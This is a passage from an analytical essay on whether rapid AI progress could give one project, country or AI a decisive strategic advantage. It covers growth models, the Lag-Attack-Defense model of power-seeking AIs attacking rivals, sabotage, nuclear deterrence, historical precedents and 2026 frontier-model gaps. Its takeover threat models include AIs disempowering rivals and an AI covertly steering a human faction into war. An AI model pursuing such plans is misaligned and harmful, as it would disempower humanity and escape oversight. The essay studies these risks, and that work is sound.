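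In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output, and a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Grace added that until an AI does most of its own improving, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

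One reply is the hoarder in the earlier example, which produces only a tenth of the world's ideas but stays ahead because it also uses everyone else's. Its rivals could respond by sharing ideas only among themselves. They would then gain 90 ideas a year to the hoarder's ten, and Hanson's condition would apply in full. Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would be easy to form, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and argued that a successful coalition would count as a project that could win. This seems to concede part of the point, since a coalition of most of the world's researchers is very different from one small team.

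A member of the reading group argued instead that a project need not outgrow the whole economy if it can outmatch a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that the project would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with stealing theirs.

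Equal feedback keeps projects' relative sizes constant if growth is exponential, but if a project's growth rate rises with its size, the same feedback gives more to whichever project is already ahead. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a project that starts out tiny, and weaker if one project is already large when growth begins to accelerate.

### Will AI progress accelerate by itself?

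Many models of AI improving AI use the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is a measure of AI capability or efficiency. Growth is exponential if *r* = 1 and slower than exponential if *r* is less than 1. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. The formula 1/(*T* − *t*) is the case where *r* = 2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. The curve could still fit a period of history before some limit takes over.

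Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date, for instance when d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*. One such path goes through 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in successive years. A rival one year behind would be at a quarter of the leader's level when the leader reaches 16, then at a sixteenth, then at a 256th. A lead can therefore widen without limit even if the leader's level is finite at every date.

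How much faster progress widens a lead depends largely on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes for an AI to help build its successor. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. A rival six months behind is two generations behind if the generation time is three months, and 26 generations behind if it is one week. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. If growth is exponential after that, the ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's stops widening. If capability levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later and the lead disappears. Ord still counts a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of AI that improves AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

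*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI research has reached the accelerating kind of growth. Its basic model adds up two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find new ones. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to improve the algorithms. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent, with human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the pace by only 0.8 percent, growth slows unless developers keep adding people or chips.

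Cunningham and colleagues measure the capability of current AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, but they see signs that it has been rising. On these numbers, a leader's head start would not yet compound through feedback alone. They also warn that the figure could pass 15 percent and then fall back, since research might run short of data, people or computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power would reduce the value of a lead in algorithms and increase the value of a lead in chips.

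*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software because developers can use an improved AI for the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for new factories. Based on preliminary evidence, the paper considers an explosion driven by software alone possible, and describes it as fitting years of progress into months or less. If three years of progress at the old pace took six months, a rival six months behind would lag by what used to be three years of progress.

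### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

A country that outgrew everyone else could get a DSA without attacking anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this could happen. Today a country cannot turn economic output directly into more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and more workers would produce more output. If a country's output starts at *Y*₀, it follows the path

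*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

so a larger economy grows faster. The economy of the United States is about eight times the size of Britain's. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would remain so. Under this equation, it would be 15 times as large halfway to the date at which the American curve becomes infinite, and about 71 times as large nine-tenths of the way there.

These figures assume that the two countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If countries trade, the comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if the other 75 percent traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. This is Hanson's condition, applied to a country rather than a small project. Forethought finds it plausible that AI could raise the American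 share above half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to other output grew eightfold, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, the American share would be about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could make up the loss quickly if its economy was doubling every few weeks. It could also threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead.

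Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to a widening lead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and that alone made similar systems easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, others can train on the output, and buyers can take apart the robots and chips they obtain. Even if American companies had the only AGI, they would compete to sell its services to places like Germany, where factories and workers already exist. Much of the new machinery would then be built outside the United States and used there to build the next generation.

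A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind, but is unsure whether any country would make one. It suggests that such an effort might come from a group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs, or from a bloc of allies that extended the existing export controls on AI chips. In the earlier formula, these are ways to keep *c* low while *g* rises.

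If technology eventually reached its limits, the other countries could catch up. The leader might prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim most of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the leader could then use far more energy than the other countries, and they might never catch up.

Forethought gives the example of a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a competitor will catch up in nine months, the company's capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight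 and a half years to reach $400 trillion. Forethought later judged the company's success more plausible than this, because an explosion in software might by then have produced AI well beyond AGI, which could make physical capital double faster. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene, and Forethought expects the government to have very strong security reasons to intervene.

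## When does a lead let one actor prevail?

A lead lets an actor take over only if the actor can turn it into control before its rivals protect themselves or strike back.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the problem as a race between an attack and a defence in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. The draft does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and Kirk-Giannini's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, does not include it.

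The simplest version has two power-seeking AIs and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (*T*) runs from the moment an AGI exists until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It can end before the AI is superintelligent.
- *Lag time* (*L*) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* (*A*) is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, which permanently disempowers any AI that has no defence.
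- *Defence time* (*D*) is how long an AI needs to prepare a defence, which then stops every attack.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can attack at time *T* + *A*, and its rival is safe at time *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

Takeoff time is the same on both sides, so it cancels out and leaves *A* < *L* + *D*.

In the earlier example, Alder's and Birch's takeoffs each last three days, and Birch starts seven days after Alder. Suppose that, after takeoff, preparing an attack takes eight days and preparing a defence takes two. Alder can attack on day 11 and Birch is not safe until day 12, so Alder wins. If preparing an attack took ten days, Alder would not be ready until day 13, and Birch would survive. If both takeoffs lasted three years, all these dates would be later by the same amount and the outcomes would not change.

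In the model, the leader has the advantage because a rival's defence must take less time to prepare than the leader's attack, by at least the length of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence ends up shaping the future, so they count dominant AIs rather than governments.

### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, but ranking them roughly is enough to give a minimum probability that the leader wins. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins whatever the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins before its rival finishes its takeoff. If the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence, the leader wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

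Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person might assign a probability of 0.90 to the lag being the longest of the three times and 0.02 to the defence being the longest. The leader wins in both cases, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.92. In the remaining 0.08, where the attack takes longest, the outcome may or may not be unipolar. These numbers only illustrate the method.

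For a more exact answer, they give each time an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) and assume normal distributions. They work through two cases, shown here in days:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (standard deviation 3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | About 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

With the 15-day lag, the attack takes on average 12 days longer than the lag and the defence combined. The standard deviation of this gap is about 4.4 days, so the leader's chance of winning is only 0.003. This chance is very sensitive to the attack time. If the average attack took 15 days instead of 30 and nothing else changed, it would rise to about 0.75.

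Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, based on cybersecurity research. Suppose a system has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw. If both have the resources to find all hundred, the defender can repair them all. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. Since advanced AIs could invest a great deal, this seems to weaken the case for expecting attacks to be quicker. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that people disagree about which threats from advanced AI are most plausible, and that much of current understanding comes from extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments. Any figures for attack and defence times are therefore mostly guesses.

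### When takeoff time matters after all

Takeoff time cancels out because the model assumes that both AIs take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one reason why they might not: making an AI safe could impose an "alignment tax" that leaves it slightly less capable than a rival without the same constraints. If the leader's takeoff lasts *T*₁ and its rival's lasts *T*₂, the leader wins if

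*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁).

Suppose a careful leader starts its takeoff three months before its rival but needs 12 months to complete it, while the rival needs eight. After takeoff, the leader needs two months to attack and the rival needs one to defend itself. The leader would finish its attack 14 months after starting its takeoff, but the rival would be safe after 12. If both takeoffs were ten times faster, the leader would win, because it would finish its attack after 3.2 months and the rival would not be safe until 4.8 months. A faster takeoff helps this leader by reducing the time it loses to caution, but would hurt a leader that relied on having the quicker takeoff.

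Faster AIs would probably prepare both attacks and defences faster. If both times are divided by *s* while the lag stays the same, the condition becomes *A* − *D* < *sL*. In the case with a probability of 0.003, the averages give 27 < 15*s*, so the leader would probably win if the AIs worked more than 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up would make no difference if the lag were also divided by *s*. It would also make no difference if 20 of the attack's 30 days went on physical steps that no amount of intelligence could shorten, because the rival would always be safe within 18 days.

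Bostrom's view that speed matters through the lag therefore holds in a modified form. For the leader to prevail, the lag has to be long compared with the time an attack takes, so a fast takeoff helps the leader if it shortens attacks more than it shortens the lag. A takeoff can also lengthen the lag if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, because a long time may pass between the first AI to make a jump and the second. Having many projects in the field would shorten that gap.

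Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom's view that a late burst of growth helps the leader. In the simple model, the shape of a takeoff has no effect because timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds. They accept that the shape would matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability, as it does in many economic models of conflict. That assumption seems more realistic, since a defence that works against an equal may not work against an AI a hundred times as capable.

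### Leaders that weigh the risks

In the simple model, the leader always attacks. Later versions let it compare the value of winning (*W*), of attacking and failing (*F*), and of not attacking (*N*). If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is the better choice when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

If a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader, a failed attack 5 and not attacking 10, the leader should attack whenever its chance of success is above about 5 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −200, the chance has to be above 70 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more to an AI than the alternatives, because a rival it leaves alone may interfere with its plans or eventually overtake it. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

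Allowing the second AI to attack as well changes little, because its attack succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and the leader may strike while the second AI is still preparing. Uncertainty about which AI is ahead matters more. An AI that may be behind is less likely to win by attacking and more likely to need a defence, so it has more reason to defend. But North and South, the two states that could each disarm the other, had no defence, so the fear of an attack was a reason to strike first. Whether uncertainty makes rivals more cautious therefore depends on whether a reliable defence is available.

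Extra rivals also make a unipolar outcome less likely. The leader has to divide its resources among several attacks and beat every rival's defence. If it independently had a 92 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have about a 66 percent chance of beating them all.

The model also leaves out bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational opponents may fight even when a deal would leave both better off, if they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems apply here, since the leader could accept a concession and then attack anyway. A commenter on *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Several AIs could then act like one AI whose goals are a compromise between theirs, much as Consensus-1 does. The same commenter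 expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because the leader could use its information and resources in many ways besides attacking or defending.

### How large a lead is enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness gives some of the boldest estimates. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough if an intelligence explosion is rapid, because AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time.

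Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War at 20 to 30 years, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's, but only if the lag doesn't shrink as progress speeds up. The comparison is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition didn't try to govern the country after the war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite clear technological dominance.

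A commenter on Forethought's analysis argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion. But this assumes that other countries don't attack it or impose a very strict trade embargo, and a country that saw itself falling behind might well do either.

The required lead looks larger when measured in economic terms. If Christiano's billion-dollar project became 10,000 times as productive, it would do the work of a $10 trillion budget, only about a tenth of the world's annual output. A member of Katja Grace's reading group replied that a project may only have to outmatch the right armed forces, which would reduce the requirement to a few percent of world output in peacetime. The same member suggested that an AI could undermine cooperation among its opponents, as the Italian mafia did with the police,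 and so avoid facing them all together.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Governments can greatly expand their armed forces when they feel threatened, as they did in the Second World War. The part the project has to outmatch therefore stays small only if the project acts quickly or in secret.

One actor also has to control the lead. Grace notes that all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a DSA, because different organizations might control them. Control is usually split in this way when an inventor sells a new technology.

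### Coalitions against the leader

Christiano expects small groups with a technological lead to fall behind larger ones, since they usually gain more by selling a technology than by keeping it to themselves. In wartime they have more reason to keep it from enemies, but he expects them to share it with allies until at most a handful of factions are left. Sharing would help the followers considerably in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. If one of them finished a defence and gave it to the others, the leader would have to attack before the quickest defender was ready, with no extra time for the slower ones.

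A coalition can also form around the leader, but some of its members could later form a smaller coalition and leave the rest behind. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Under its model of accelerating growth, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Like Bostrom's sixty conspirators, people who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that a single country faces less risk of splitting because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

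### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals can act before the leader is ready to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state which tries to monopolize power through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both.

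Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state's AI project would endanger its rivals even if the state kept control of the AI, since it could then threaten them, and that an AI outside the state's control could threaten everyone. Rivals could respond with anything from espionage and covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the state could not easily protect its project. Building the data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction, and insiders and hackers would still be a risk.

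Early sabotage is another reason why takeoff time may matter, because a state doesn't need an AGI of its own to disrupt someone else's. Let *S* be the time from the start of the leader's takeoff until its rivals can detect the project and disable it. To prevail, the leader needs

*T* + *A* < *S*

as well as *A* < *L* + *D*, and here takeoff time doesn't cancel out. If an attack takes ten days and rivals need three months, a leader with a three-day takeoff can act in time, but one with a one-year takeoff can't. However, if rivals notice the preparations and act before the takeoff begins, even a three-day takeoff may come too late.

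It is less clear that states would carry out such threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. They do say that maintaining MAIM would require states to make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, and that inspections could help them distinguish such a project from ordinary AI services. Without such measures, a rival might attack a harmless data centre or fail to notice a dangerous one.

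States might also agree to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be very unstable, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is less pessimistic. Its model sets the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, and states' choices depend on the gap in their capabilities and on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. If the possible harm outweighs what each state expects to gain from racing, pausing is rational for both. Under other conditions a race is the only stable outcome, and in another case the result depends on whether the states trust each other.

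### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider the threat of such retaliation central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

Even a very large lead may not amount to a DSA if rivals keep this capability. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues it cares about most. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly seems to be a DSA in Bostrom's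 sense.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a state disarm a nuclear rival without taking significant casualties. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. An attack that removed the other side's ability to retaliate could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

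Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of Carnegie, think such a capability is very hard to achieve, even with advanced AI, mainly because it would have to work almost perfectly. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each of a country's 200 separate launchers, the chance of disabling them all would be only about 13 percent. The attacker also couldn't test the whole operation in advance, and the defender has cheap ways to make success less certain.

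This uncertainty matters a great deal under the earlier rule for when to attack. A government that values victory at 1, peace at 0.5 and nuclear retaliation at −50 should attack only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. An AI with its own goals might accept worse odds, particularly if it cared little about losing cities and expected copies of itself to survive.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example by encouraging riskier military postures and leaving leaders less time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries will take in using AI for nuclear purposes. A state that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might strike early, even though its rival's lead was too small to be decisive.

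Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A fast takeoff and slow bureaucracies both make this more likely. The kind of advance also matters, because rivals would probably notice a huge new missile defence system and have time to respond, but they might not notice that a state had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected.

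The leader's own institutions would also take time to adapt. Even if its technology changed overnight, its armed forces would have to test the new systems, revise their doctrine and rehearse a plan with thousands of steps and no room for error. Takeoff might then take only days while an attack still took months or years to prepare, which would give rivals more time to build their defences.

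## What past and present technological leads show

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that had tested an atomic bomb. The monopoly ended without producing a world government, so it is relevant to both the link from a lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and the link from a DSA to a singleton.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. Some hawks, including senior members of the military, argued for such a "preventive war", although according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. The United States could also have used threats. Pimpale counts nuclear weapons as a "public capability", which an actor can reveal and still use, so the threat alone may make others back down. (A secret drone swarm is a "covert capability",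 because rivals who knew about it could neutralize it.) But the Soviet Union did not back down very far. It opposed an American plan to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb.

The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, which is one reason to doubt that it could have won outright. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe, so by their estimate the American lead was very large but not decisive.

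The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that a lead can survive some leaks. That seems right for bombs, because a stolen design doesn't come with uranium or the plants to process it, but whoever steals AI weights needs only enough chips to run them.

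The American nuclear advantage outlasted the American nuclear monopoly. Pimpale, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, writes that the United States could have struck without facing massive retaliation from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. The period lasted that long because the Soviet Union needed a way to deliver its bombs as well as the bombs themselves. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew to more than a thousand bombs. The United States may therefore have been closer to a decisive strategic advantage in the early 1950s, after its monopoly had ended, than in 1946, when it had only about nine bombs.

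Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, rejected preventive war because of the expected death toll. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said. Unless the United States had a DSA, his restraint isn't evidence about what the holder of one would do. If it had one, the link from DSA to singleton failed. If not, the link from lead to DSA failed, even for a lead in the most powerful weapon in the world. At least one of the two links therefore failed, however a war would have gone.

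### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. A member of Katja Grace's reading group offered these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that small groups with better technology had defeated empires of millions at least twice, so it was not a fluke.

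The conquests are evidence about whether a technological lead gives a DSA, although only within a region. They are little help in testing whether rapid progress creates leads. The Spaniards had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships because the two hemispheres had developed separately for thousands of years, not because of a recent burst of progress in Spain.

Another member of the group objected that the Spaniards had won largely by killing or capturing their opponents' leaders and by accidentally spreading diseases they were immune to. The timing supports this objection. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

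Bostrom's definition includes advantages other than technology, so immunity could be part of a DSA. But the more the diseases contributed, the less we can learn from the conquests about what better technology achieves by itself. An actor might also have a DSA without knowing it, since nobody in Cortés's army could have predicted the epidemic.

A third member of the group also disputed the number of conquerors, pointing out that far more than a few hundred people fought on the Spanish side. Many local rebels joined, wrongly expecting to keep a favoured position afterwards. At the siege of the Aztec capital, warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too. He said an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the fighting stops.

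Kokotajlo's reply makes the conquests a better model of how a takeover might happen, but weaker evidence that a technological lead is decisive. If the Spaniards needed local allies, their advantage was decisive against divided opponents, but it was not a DSA that would hold against any response, because their opponents could have united against them. Whether a lead of a given size is enough may then depend as much on the opponents' politics as on the technology.

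The argument that small forces conquered empires twice also leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés had, and only four of them survived. Florida had no emperor to take hostage and no capital to seize, which may partly explain the failure. People discuss Cortés and Pizarro because they won, so we can't infer from their victories how often a small, well-armed group succeeds. The two conquests also aren't independent trials, since disease and internal conflict helped the Spaniards in both.

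### Industrialisation as a precedent

The Industrial Revolution gives evidence on two links. Technology improved much faster than before, so we can use the period to check whether speed put one country far ahead. The wars industrial states fought against others can also help show how large a lead had to be before it was decisive.

Kokotajlo approaches the question of size through Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to compare players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, that player's chance of winning is

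1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

which is about 91 percent for a difference of 400 points. By Kokotajlo's rough estimate, Germany in 1939 was 400 points above Poland, and also 400 points above the entire world as it had been in about 1910. Kokotajlo claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state would have had at least this advantage over the combined world of thirty years earlier. This is the basis for Kokotajlo's view that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive.

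Most of the evidence on technological leads comes from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. In a fight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only the ammunition they could carry would limit how many older aircraft the newer ones could shoot down.

An Elo rating measures strength as a single number that a player carries from one game to the next. This works for chess, where a player needs only a board, but a state's strength depends on the supply chains of its time. If the Germany of 1939 had arrived in 1910, it would have had limited reserves of fuel and munitions, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality to replace them. Its tanks might have beaten every army they met until they ran out of fuel. Earlier armies could live off the land and use captured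 weapons, but by the First World War guns and railways were so specialised that an army often couldn't use what it captured.

Germany might have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, or rebuilt its industry within a year or two. The objection is also weaker against a state that develops a thirty-year lead over its contemporaries, because it would have built the necessary industry along the way. But it would still have to import whatever it lacked from countries thirty years behind, which might refuse to sell. The number of years a state is ahead therefore doesn't by itself determine how much military strength it has.

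However, no state got thirty years ahead of all the others, so the link from speed to lead did not hold among the great powers. As Kokotajlo acknowledges, at least a few states were always at the front, and they kept each other in check. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, the *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched the larger *Warrior* a year later. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain built in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which were the largest fleet in the world. Germany launched its first comparable ship in 1908. Each new type of ship may have been able to defeat a whole fleet of the old type, but a rival launched its own within two years.

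Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself. It banned the export of some machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but spies and entrepreneurs got round the bans. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and helped build similar machines there from memory. Kokotajlo argues that an AI project could keep its secrets better, because a whole economy leaks more than a single project. This is plausible for research results, but less so for a product that a company sells to millions of users.

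Leads over countries that had not industrialised were much longer and often decisive. Kokotajlo thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. But even these leads were decisive only while they lasted. Ethiopia, for example, bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

### The leading AI companies in 2026

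Lags between AI developers are measured in months or days. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks them with its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate.

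On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public lead at the top of the index had therefore lasted eight days at most. OpenAI can hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in that time, so it must already have been developing its own model, and the two companies were probably close all along. As with Alder and Birch, the size of an advance over the previous record shows very little about how far behind the nearest rival is.

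Google and OpenAI also repeatedly passed each other the winter before. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 154.2 in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7 in March. These steps equal between three weeks and two months of progress, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the steps. This is evidence against the idea that rapid progress by itself separates the first company from the second.

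### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The lag between these models and the best closed ones therefore roughly measures how long only a few leading companies have a capability.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If its estimated score has to be higher than the older model's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of eight points also suggests a longer lag, because eight points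 of progress takes nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI also compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to December 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The gap peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, ranked between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch's later data, which puts it roughly five to eight months behind.

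Nearly all the leading Chinese models in that comparison were open-weight, so the two lags largely measure the same thing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) separates them using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so lags measured at release look shorter than averages over time.

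Other studies measure particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it matched one that was almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

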